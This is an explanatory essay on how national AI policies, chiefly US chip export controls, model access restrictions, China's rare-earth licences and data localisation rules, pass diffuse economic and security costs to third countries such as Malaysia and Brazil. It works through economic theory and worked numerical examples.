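# Diffuse international harms from national AI policies and how to anticipate them

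## What counts as a harm passed on to another country?

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a government licence for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US officials want the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to keep computing power away from companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The five countries were not the target.

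Governments make AI policy for their own reasons, such as security, jobs or control over their citizens' data. They forbid some exports without a licence (export controls) and require companies to store or process data inside the country (data localisation). They also subsidise chip factories and computing power, and set the terms on which datacentres, which house the servers AI runs on, draw electricity from the grid. Any of these policies can change what people pay, or what they can get, in countries that had no say in them. Economists call an effect of one country's policy on people in another, good or bad, a spillover. A third country is one that neither made the policy nor is its intended target. Malaysia can therefore be a third country even under a rule that names it, if the rule is aimed at Chinese companies.

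Spillovers are hard to avoid in AI because so few places make the hardware. Large US companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most AI chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the whole hardware chain as dependent on it. The most advanced chips also need lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes, which cost 220 million dollars or more each (World Bank, *World Development Report 2026*, 2026). Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, together held 63% of the market for DRAM, the standard kind of memory chip, in the second quarter of 2026, while Micron of the United States held 24% and China's CXMT held 10%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

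Most of the finished chips go to the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the world's new AI computing power (compute) since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. Much of the rest of the world rents compute, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure (servers rented over the internet) in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Users are more widely spread, with middle-income countries accounting for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank. A Brazilian maize farmer who photographs a diseased plant for a chatbot may depend on an Indian developer, an American model, a Taiwanese factory and Chinese minerals, and therefore on the governments of all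 four places.

### Why small costs go uncontested

Much of the harm passed along this chain is diffuse, meaning that it is spread over so many people or countries that no one victim has much reason or power to contest it. Suppose one country's policy adds 10 dollars to the price of each of the 5 million phones that a country of 60 million people imports in a year. The importing country pays an extra 50 million dollars that year, or about 83 cents per person.

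Together, the people harmed by the policy could gain enough from changing it, 50 million dollars, to pay for many lawyers. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why nobody hires them. If someone gets the policy changed, every phone buyer benefits, including those who did nothing. So each person weighs the whole cost of a campaign, *C*, against only their own share of the group's gain. A member who would receive a fraction *F* of the total gain *V* will act alone only if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. Here *V* is 50 million dollars and the average resident's *F* is one sixty-millionth, so the average resident won't act if doing so costs more than 83 cents. Someone who actually buys a phone has 10 dollars at stake, which is enough to justify mailing a letter of complaint.

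Olson thought that small groups often organise, as do groups with one member big enough to gain from acting alone, but that large groups need compulsion or some private reward for joining. A phone importer with a fifth of the market may have less reason to sue than its 10 million dollar share of the extra cost suggests, because if it can pass the 10 dollars on to customers, it loses only the sales that the higher price prevents. The few firms that gain from the policy can organise easily, while the phone buyers have no vote in the country that made it.

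The same logic applies between governments. If a hundred countries each lose 50 million dollars, the total is 5 billion, but each government has only its own 50 million to weigh against the damage from a quarrel with a major power, and each would prefer that another object first. A large importer or a bloc such as the European Union is most likely to object. Poorer countries also have fewer forums in which to do so. The World Bank finds that they are systematically underrepresented in international AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations.

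Olson's argument explains why people may not complain about a small harm, but their silence isn't evidence that they were harmed. They may ignore an 83-cent cost because it is too small to matter to them. The average can also understate what some people lose, since most residents in the example pay nothing while the buyer of a 100-dollar handset pays 10% more. Many bystanders' losses are also not diffuse. For example, a Malaysian datacentre operator waiting for a chip licence knows what the delay costs and has every reason to complain.

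### Harms through prices and harms outside them

The rise in the phone's price is a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through market prices. Other harms don't depend on markets. For example, carbon dioxide from a gas turbine beside a datacentre in Texas contributes to warming in Bangladesh. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generating electricity for AI datacentres caused 20.4 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, and projects 68.7 million tonnes in 2030 under current policies. Both figures are model results built up facility by facility, and both exclude emissions from making the chips and buildings.

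Losing access to AI models is another such harm. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person anywhere. While such a requirement lasts, a foreign bank cannot buy the model without permission. This can weaken security because, as the World Bank points out, fraud detection and cyberdefence need up-to-date models to keep pace with attackers. An intruder who gets into one country's systems may also use them to reach its neighbours.

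Economists separate the two because, by a standard argument, a price effect does not make the world as a whole worse off. When the price of a phone rises by 10 dollars, the buyer loses 10 dollars and the seller gains 10 dollars, so the effect is a transfer. Anyone who buys memory chips slightly raises the price for the next buyer, and a government that had to answer for every such effect would have to answer for even routine purchases. In a competitive economy with no missing markets, the price rise is also useful because it directs scarce chips to the buyers willing to pay most for them.

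The argument assumes that somebody gains the 10 dollars. If a policy has moved production to a costlier factory or added compliance paperwork, the 10 dollars pays for the extra labour and materials, and nobody gains it. The higher price also keeps some people from buying. Suppose the country in the example would have bought 5.5 million phones at the old price, and that this price just covered the cost of making them. Each of the half-million people who now go without loses between 0 and 10 dollars of value. If the average loss is 5 dollars, that adds another 2.5 million dollars, which no seller receives.

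Even a pure transfer takes money from particular people. Within one country, the tax system can in principle compensate them, but no treasury compensates phone buyers in one country for what they lose to chip shareholders in another. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, moving a dollar from someone with an income of 2,000 dollars a year to someone with 50,000 does 25 times as much harm as good. The assumption is an ethical one, and a reader who values every dollar equally will not accept the figure of 25.

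Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz made a more technical objection in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986). Where people can insure against every risk and borrow freely, small transfers through prices cancel out without any loss of efficiency. They proved that this generally fails when some insurance is missing, or when buyers and sellers know different things. Price changes then affect efficiency as well as distribution, and some set of taxes would in general make some people better off and nobody worse off. For example, a small cloud company in Nairobi may close after a jump in server prices if it cannot insure against the jump or borrow to get through it, even though it would have been profitable in most years. The theorem establishes that a better arrangement exists, but does not show whether any government could find it or how large the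 loss is.

Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger (now chief economist of the World Trade Organization) supplied a further reply in *An Economic Theory of GATT* (1999), a study of what trade agreements are for. It turns on the terms of trade, the prices a country gets for its exports relative to what it pays for imports. A small country cannot move world prices, so it bears the cost of its own trade restrictions. A large country can push part of the cost abroad. By buying less it lowers the price that foreigners receive, and by selling less it raises the price that they pay. In the model, a government's welfare $W$ depends on the price at home, $p$, and the world price, $p^w$, and a tariff $\tau$ changes it by

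$$\frac{dW}{d\tau} = W_p\,\frac{dp}{d\tau} + W_{p^w}\,\frac{\partial p^w}{\partial \tau}$$

The term in the local price $p$ covers all the government's domestic aims, including favours to industry. The term in the world price $p^w$ covers what the government gains at foreigners' expense. Governments all restrict trade too much when they pursue that gain, and their policies would be jointly efficient if they ignored it.

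A transfer from one country to another can leave the world poorer. In a hypothetical example, an export restriction brings the exporting country 40 million dollars through higher prices but costs it 15 million in lost sales. Foreigners lose that 40 million, plus 10 million in value from purchases they give up. The exporter gains 25 million dollars overall, foreigners lose 50 million, and the world loses 25 million.

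A government that ignores foreigners' losses will tend to restrict chip exports more than one that counts them, whatever its goal. This holds even though governments justify chip controls by security rather than profit, and even though a control can leave the exporter poorer too. The countries that design the chips or make the lithography machines are also large in Bagwell and Staiger's sense, because their policies can change world prices.

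### Separating policy from the boom

Even if phones do cost 10 dollars more, someone still has to show that policy is the reason, which is unusually hard in AI because demand has been growing so fast. In the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), the index of world imports of servers, graphics chips and related parts rises by 111% between the last quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, while the index for all goods rises by less than 4%. (The customs categories include some hardware unrelated to AI and miss some that is related.) US controls on advanced chips for China date from October 2022, so they were in place throughout that rise, but it happened because companies wanted AI servers, not because of the controls. The World Bank cites projections that five US technology companies alone will spend more than 750 billion dollars in 2026.

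The effects of AI demand count as effects of policy only to the extent that policy changed that demand. Policy can also change supply, by closing off a source of chips or paying for a new factory. Whether policy changes demand or supply, its effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the policy. In the phone example, if AI companies' demand for memory chips would have added 8 of the 10 dollars anyway, the policy added 2 dollars to the price of each phone. That comes to 10 million dollars, or 17 cents per person, a fifth of the original figure.

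Researchers cannot observe a counterfactual, so they have to construct one. Xie and colleagues do this for emissions by modelling the same datacentres, with the same electricity use, under different futures for the power grid. On a path to net zero by 2050, emissions in 2030 are 48.3 million tonnes instead of 68.7 million. In the model, grid policy alone accounts for this 20.4 million tonne difference. But the model runs cannot show how many tonnes are due to governments that subsidised datacentres or sped up their planning approval, because every run includes the same datacentres.

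Three questions apply to any claim that one country's AI policy has harmed another: through what channel the harm reaches the other country, what counterfactual the claimant measures it against, and how much harm remains after subtracting any gains.

The harm a policy causes abroad can look smaller when compared with what would have happened without the policy. The World Bank warns against treating geopolitics as the main obstacle to AI in developing countries, many of which lack reliable electricity, connectivity or trained staff. A clinic without power would have had no diagnostic software even if there had been no export control.

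The gains are large enough to matter. Because a few companies had already paid for the research, the cost of processing a million tokens (fragments of text) with a model comparable to GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from about 20 dollars in late 2022 to 7 cents by late 2024, according to the World Bank. Federal Reserve data show that Mexico's and Vietnam's exports of AI-related hardware to the United States each roughly doubled between early 2022 and mid-2025. Gains have to pass the same test as losses, though, and most of these probably come from the AI boom rather than from national policies. It also makes sense to set a country's export earnings against its own more expensive imports, but not against another country's losses, since a new server factory in Vietnam does nothing for a phone buyer in Kenya.

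### Does a state owe foreigners anything?

A government can cost foreigners 50 million dollars without wronging them, because whether it wrongs them depends on what duties it had to them.

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti argues that a state owes something to the foreigners its decisions affect. He compares states, which might once have been like owners of separate mansions, to families in a crowded apartment block, where what one household does affects the others. He reasons that people on both sides of a border have equal moral worth and that a state's exclusive control over its territory and resources shuts everyone else out of them, so states hold this power partly in trust for outsiders. The duties he derives from this are modest. A government may still put its own citizens first, but it must consider the interests of affected foreigners,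 give them some way to be heard, and avoid harming them where its own people would lose nothing by it.

On the opposing view, governments answer to their own citizens, who elect them, fund them and have to obey them. Thomas Nagel defended a version of this view in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He argued that duties of economic fairness hold only between people who live under the same sovereign authority, although duties to refrain from violence and to relieve extreme need hold everywhere. There are also practical worries that a government serving people abroad could use them as an excuse for failing its own voters, and that if it accepts a disadvantage to spare foreigners harm, other governments may not do the same.

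People disagree less about whether emissions and weakened security count as harms than about whether higher prices do. Someone who thinks states need only avoid damaging one another can still count carbon dioxide emissions as damage, but will probably say that nobody has a right to keep buying phones at last year's price. Benvenisti's argument does not exclude higher prices, because it starts from people who bear the consequences of a decision they had no voice in.

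In the phone example, suppose a different rule would meet the government's aim at no extra cost to its own citizens and save the foreign buyers 50 million dollars. Benvenisti would say that the government must adopt that rule, while a strict believer in national accountability would call doing so a courtesy. If that rule cost the government's own citizens 5 million dollars, even Benvenisti's minimum would leave the government free to refuse it, provided that it had considered the effects abroad and heard the people who would bear them.

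## How do controls on AI chips and models reach countries they are not aimed at?

A datacentre in Malaysia may need the US government's permission to buy a chip that a Taiwanese company made and that has never been in the United States, because US export law can apply to products wherever they are in the world.

The simplest case is a re-export, which is a shipment from one country outside the US to another. If a Singaporean company buys a server built in Texas and sells it to a customer in Brazil, it needs a US licence whenever a direct shipment from Texas to Brazil would need one. A sale between two companies inside Malaysia can also need a US licence.

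Most AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so the United States relies on the foreign direct product rule to control them. The rule applies US law to a foreign-made item if the item, or a major part of the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain US technology or software. Suppose a British company designs a powerful AI chip and a Taiwanese factory makes it on American machines. The British company may then need a US licence to sell the chip in Jakarta, even though no American firm takes part in the sale. The version of the rule for advanced chips first applied to shipments to China in 2022, and has covered every destination since January 2025.

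Under the minimum-content (*de minimis*) rule, a foreign product containing controlled US parts is normally exempt from US export law if those parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few embargoed destinations such as North Korea. A Thai machine worth 100,000 dollars with 20,000 dollars of controlled US parts could go to Vietnam without a US licence. Regulators can remove this exemption, and have done so for some AI chips.

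Foreign companies with no American office obey these rules because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put them on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that cuts them off from US products.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the widest use of these powers. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy with few limits. Countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, could expect to be refused licences. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Singapore, were in a middle tier with a cap on purchases.

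The caps used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had introduced to stop companies designing chips just under the older limits. For a single chip,

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

where $M$ is the number of multiply-and-add operations that the chip can do per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 495 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. For a group of chips, the figures add up.

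Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and could double that by signing an agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards the cap, and companies that passed security checks had separate, larger allowances. The basic cap was the same for every country regardless of population, so it allowed about 35 H100s per million people in India and 36,000 per million in Estonia.

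Nvidia and Oracle criticized the rule immediately. The European Commission also objected, because the rule put ten EU members in the top tier and the other 17 in the middle tier. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule can only have harmed third countries through contracts that buyers delayed or changed in the four months before the announcement.

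The episode fits Olson's account of who organises. The buyers' losses would have been spread over more than a hundred countries, while Nvidia's would have fallen on a single company. Foreign buyers probably benefited from having a rich American company on their side.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

In January 2026 the United States loosened its chip controls on China, which could also harm third countries. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The main example is Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory.

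To qualify, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from customers in the United States for use there. It must also certify that making the chips for China will not take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. Shipments to China can total no more than half of what US customers have received of the same product, measured in processing power.

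The rule does not give buyers outside the United States the same protection. Suppose US customers have received 300,000 H200s, so that up to 150,000 may go to China. If TSMC's production lines are full, the capacity for those 150,000 chips has to come from other orders, and the exporter has certified only that it won't come from American ones. The exporter could delay an Indian bank's order by six months without breaching the certificate. The certificate also doesn't cover memory makers' capacity, although every H200 carries 141 gigabytes of memory that competes for production lines with the memory in phones and laptops.

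The text allows delays for customers in third countries, but it is not evidence that any have occurred. Factories are not always full, and Nvidia has its own reasons to keep foreign customers happy, so these customers may not have had to wait longer.

The case-by-case policy also affects where Chinese companies put their computers, because it applies only to chips going to China or Macau. A company headquartered in China that wants the same H200s for a datacentre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. It therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for a datacentre in Shanghai than for one in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most datacentres, so Malaysia may lose the investment.

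### The November 2026 rule

The rule of 19 November 2026, with which this account began, has two main parts that affect bystanders differently.

The licence list names five countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion (chips ending up with a forbidden user) unacceptable there. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. A buyer is exempt if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports.

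This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones even if BIS grants every licence. Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 chips that it expects to rent out for 2 dollars an hour each, 70% of the time. A six-month wait for a licence costs it about 6 million dollars in revenue, while Google can bring chips into its own Malaysian data centre without that wait. Customers in the region may then rent from Google instead. That would be trade diversion, a shift of business from one country's firms to another's because a policy changed their relative costs. The exemption may also weaken opposition to the licence requirement, since the American companies best placed to fight it are exempt.

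The other part is about customers. Suppliers now need a licence to supply chips to a datacentre anywhere in the world if they know the datacentre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster, this threshold applies to a single datacentre or to several that work together as one, and the minimum-content allowance does not apply. The control also covers a datacentre that bought its chips for other customers and later takes on Chinese ones. Systems that only recommend products or posts, as online shops and social media do, are exempt.

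Before this rule, companies could legally rent out chips where they were barred from selling them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 BIS advisory opinion, repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Datacentres that already serve such customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future restrictions.

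For a datacentre with no Chinese customers, the remote-access part mostly means more checks on who its customers are. The country part affects much more of the ordinary economy, because a Brazilian hospital group or an Indonesian university needs a licence for its own chips even if it has no connection to China. The arms-embargo list also includes Haiti, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which are not rivals in AI but face the same presumption of denial as Russia when they try to import advanced chips.

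The rule took effect two months before public comments close on 19 January 2027, because US law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult first.

### How the five governments responded

None of the five governments has threatened to retaliate. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told datacentre operators to comply and promised to ask Washington how the licences would work. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence that datacentre tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules, and that "we cannot simply accuse".

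Singapore's government responded that it was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies using their links with it to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). According to the same article, a Thai vice minister said his country was prepared and would look more closely at datacentres, and Indonesia said it was asking industry about the likely effects. Brazil's government is assessing the impact (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*). Projects that could suffer there include a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy and private datacentres under a tax-incentive scheme called Redata (Queiroz, 2026, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*).

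By 1 December Malaysia had taken a firmer position. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that the country would accept a US condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. It would reject anything that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar was describing wider negotiations, while the November licence requirement concerns chips coming into Malaysia.

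These replies may be mild partly because objecting is risky. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system.

Malaysia had already tried to cooperate. On 14 July 2025, while the United States was considering special restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export, tranship or transit advanced AI chips of US origin. The direct cost was probably small, since the permit applied to chips leaving Malaysia and most of those in its datacentres were meant to stay. A legitimate re-exporter borrowing at 10% a year would pay about 82,000 dollars in interest for a 30-day wait on servers worth 10 million dollars, under 1% of their value. Malaysia also had to pay for inspections,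 and it took on responsibility for enforcing another country's policy. Sixteen months after the permit rule began, the United States imposed the licence requirement on Malaysia anyway.

### Cutting off a model

A provider can switch off access to an AI model overnight, so controls on models can reach foreigners much faster than controls on chips. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The department did this through the letter about Mythos and Fable described earlier, which required a licence for foreign users anywhere. The Diffusion Rule had contained a general control on the trained parameters of advanced models, but it was never enforced either.

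A requirement that covers foreigners anywhere is hard to meet by blocking only the people it covers, because they include a foreign engineer in California as well as one in Nairobi. A company that can't check every user's nationality may have to withdraw the model from everyone.

Users abroad lost access to the two models for 19 days. Those who could go back to an older model, or switch to a competitor's, lost only the difference in quality and the time it took to switch. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days before the interruption, so few businesses can have depended on it yet. A company that was using Mythos to find security holes in its software had more to lose, particularly if attackers had something comparable. The total loss can't be estimated from the length of the interruption alone.

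The longer-lasting harm may be that foreign customers now know the United States can cut off a model they rely on. Lawfare describes the resulting arrangement as a licensing system in practice. A foreign bank that builds its fraud detection on an American model has reason to pay for a second supplier as insurance, and it will keep paying even if the United States never cuts off a model again.

### China's rare-earth licences

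China has used similar powers. In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States, it began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals, and magnets made from them, to any country. China makes about 90% of these magnets, which go into electric motors, disk drives and chipmaking machines.

Chinese customs data show that magnet exports the following month were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. The Japanese carmaker Suzuki temporarily stopped making its Swift model because of missing parts, although Japan was not the target. Exports had recovered by August. The policy is a plausible cause of the fall, which was sudden and came straight after it, in a month when demand for magnets did not collapse. The monthly figures cannot distinguish lost sales from delayed ones, but the recovery suggests that many were delayed.

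In October 2025 China announced a much broader set of controls. Foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, compared with the usual 25% in the American minimum-content rule. A $1,000 device could therefore need a licence because it contained $1 worth of these metals. China would review applications connected with advanced chips individually. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026. If it has not extended the suspension, manufacturers in Japan or Germany now face the 0.1% rule. The suspension did not cover the April 2025 licences.

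### How large are the effects?

The early evidence on the November rule comes mainly from Malaysia, and most of it is assertion. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes an investor adviser in Johor who described "a sudden chill amid a boom" and expected projects that rely on Chinese customers to have trouble raising money. It also quotes an anonymous former manager of a Malaysian datacentre project, who said that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen" but gave no calculation.

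Share prices provide some measured evidence. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), citing The Edge Malaysia, reports that shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian contractor that builds electrical infrastructure, fell by as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November. But that figure is the lowest point of one day for one of the worst-hit companies. A proper estimate would use closing prices for the whole sector, subtract the movement of the Malaysian market, and check whether the loss lasted.

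A rough calculation shows what Malaysia might lose. Mustaffa reports that the country approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about 30 billion US dollars) of datacentre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of all approved investment. Suppose half of this, 15 billion dollars, is never invested. Malaysia would lose less than that, because most of the money spent on an AI datacentre goes on imported chips and equipment. If a fifth of the 15 billion would have become Malaysian wages, profits and taxes, the loss is 3 billion dollars, or somewhat under 90 dollars per Malaysian. Malaysia would also avoid some strain on Johor's power and water. Both the half and the fifth are assumptions, and the true loss could be far smaller.

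Losses on this scale would fall largely on a few hundred firms and their lenders, so they are not very diffuse. Local businesses and their customers might also pay more to rent computing power. That harm would be more diffuse and will take longer to appear, if it appears at all.

Despite these losses, bystander countries can also gain when trade is diverted to them. Pablo Fajgelbaum, Pinelopi Goldberg and colleagues measured such gains in *The US-China Trade War and Global Reallocations* (2024). They compared how countries' exports of thousands of products changed when the United States and China raised tariffs on each other in 2018 and 2019. If a bystander's exports of the taxed products grew faster than its exports of similar untaxed ones, the extra growth was probably a response to the tariffs. On average, bystanders sold more of the taxed products to the United States and the rest of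 the world, but less to China. Vietnam, Thailand, South Korea and Mexico were among the countries that gained most.

Fajgelbaum and colleagues found that world trade in the taxed products grew, so bystanders did more than redirect to the United States what they used to sell elsewhere. They suggest that in some countries selling more made production cheaper, as happens when a factory spreads its fixed costs over more units. But the gains varied widely, and how strongly a country's exporters responded explained more of the variation than its mix of products did.

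The study measures exports, not welfare, so it leaves out the effect on a consumer in Thailand who paid more for a diverted product. Because it compares products with one another, it also misses anything that affected all products equally, such as a general fall in investment caused by uncertainty. Tariffs also differ from export controls. A Vietnamese factory can make furniture to replace the Chinese furniture that the United States taxes, but nobody in Vietnam can make a substitute for the most advanced AI chips when the United States restricts them.

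Evidence on export controls is less encouraging for third countries. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and colleagues, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US controls. The suppliers lost an estimated 130 billion dollars in total market value. They cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, but the study found no evidence that they replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries.

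South-east Asian datacentres may be an exception. China has been unable to import the best chips legally since 2022, and its companies reportedly turned to the region to rent them, according to Mustaffa. Some of the nearly 100 billion dollars in datacentre investment that Malaysia has attracted since 2021 was therefore probably trade diversion caused by US controls. But the controls can't explain all of it. Google alone is spending 15 billion dollars there, according to Anwar, and much of that would have come with the AI boom under any export policy.

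The November rule's effect on Malaysia therefore depends heavily on what it is compared with. Malaysia loses Chinese tenants relative to the day before the rule. But it may still be better off than if the United States had never restricted chips for China, because many of those tenants would then have built their datacentres at home. This second comparison does not help a Malaysian company that borrowed to build for them, but it is the relevant one for judging whether the whole series of US controls has harmed Malaysia.

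Brazil and Indonesia now face the same licence requirement as Malaysia, but they probably have smaller gains to offset it, because they attracted less of the Chinese demand that earlier controls pushed abroad.

### The case for the controls

The US government argues that enough computing power lets a rival train models that help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and that it matters little whether the chips are in Shenzhen or rented in Johor, Malaysia. If that is right, a ban on sales that allowed unlimited rental would accomplish little. Third countries may also benefit if the controls work. The Philippines, for example, has its own reasons to want the Chinese military to have weaker AI. Such a benefit would be even more diffuse than the harms, and there is no market price to estimate it from.

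Chips are also smuggled, though the number is very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that were sent on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

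The Megaspeed case came just before the November rule. Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region, Ang writes. The company denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials searched its subsidiary in Indonesia and found unused server racks without the chips they should have held. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

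This evidence explains why Washington was worried about South-east Asia, though it consists largely of allegations about one group of companies. It does not explain why Washington chose Brazil, since none of the seven blacklisted companies is there. Politics may have influenced the timing. The rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling and came as pressure grew on the Commerce Secretary, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

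A licence requirement for all of Malaysia might burden a hospital there, whereas blacklisting seven companies would not. Defenders of the broader rule can answer that a smuggler can register a new company in a few days, while investigators may take years to catch it. But a smuggler can also move to a sixth country, and officials seem to expect this, since the Commerce Secretary has the power to add countries. Each addition would extend the licence requirement to more buyers who have nothing to do with China.

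## What do rules that keep data at home cost other countries?

A Kenyan company that runs payroll for foreign clients handles the salaries and bank details of those clients' employees every month. If a client's government, perhaps thinking only of American technology giants, requires such data to stay in the country, the Kenyan company has to set up servers there or give up its clients there.

### Four kinds of rule

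The mildest rule makes companies keep a copy of the data at home but lets them send the data anywhere. Since 2022, for example, India has required companies with electronic accounts to back them up daily on a server in India. Sweden requires companies to store accounting records in the country for seven years, according to OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025).

A local storage rule keeps data in the country and lets it leave only by exception. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017 and amended in 2025, requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telecoms companies, to store "important" data in China. But in March 2024, new provisions significantly eased China's wider procedures for sending personal data abroad, according to the law firm Nishimura & Asahi's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2025).

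Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data can go freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged equivalent to the EU's, a ruling called an adequacy decision. To send data elsewhere, companies mostly need standard contracts or approved internal rules. The Commission made 17 of these adequacy decisions between 2000 and 2023, according to *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025). The EU's top court struck down the first two arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. More than 5,300 companies had signed up to the second. The third dates from 2023, and American companies were still using it in February 2026, according to *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (Policy Center for the New South, 2026).

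The United States has an outright ban, but it covers only some data and some destinations. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 forbids American companies to sell sensitive personal data in bulk, such as health records on more than 10,000 people, to buyers in countries including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also affects companies in other countries through their contracts. For example, an American data broker that sells such data to a Brazilian company must make the buyer promise not to pass it on to the restricted countries. The ban could expand to cover AI training data. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) urges the government to use existing law to stop American firms from selling such data to Chinese labs.

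### How the cost reaches outsiders

Suppose the Kenyan payroll company earns 200,000 dollars a year in a country that adopts a local storage rule, and 30,000 of that is profit. Complying would cost 50,000 dollars a year for renting servers there, hiring someone to run them and paying for an audit, so the company leaves. It loses 30,000 dollars a year, or less if its staff can find other work. Its former clients also lose if the local replacement is more expensive or worse. A competitor with 2 million dollars of sales and 300,000 of profit would pay the 50,000 and stay. If it raises its prices to recover the money, customers in the country that made the rule bear the cost.

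Tomiura, Ito and Kang (2019), in *Effects of Regulations on Cross-border Data Flows*, asked 4,227 Japanese companies how they had responded to rules on cross-border data flows. About 8% said that data rules in China, Vietnam, India, Russia and similar countries affected them. Of these, 28% had moved data storage and processing to their own affiliate in the country, or were considering it, and 9% had moved it to a local contractor or might do so. Another 5%, about 16 companies or 0.4% of everyone surveyed, had changed, shrunk or stopped their business there, or were considering it.

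The effects were more common among companies that depend on foreign data. Among companies that collect data abroad from connected devices, such as sensors in machines, 45% reported some impact. The survey covered only companies with at least 50 employees, so it missed the small exporters least able to afford a second facility. It also did not measure what the changes cost.

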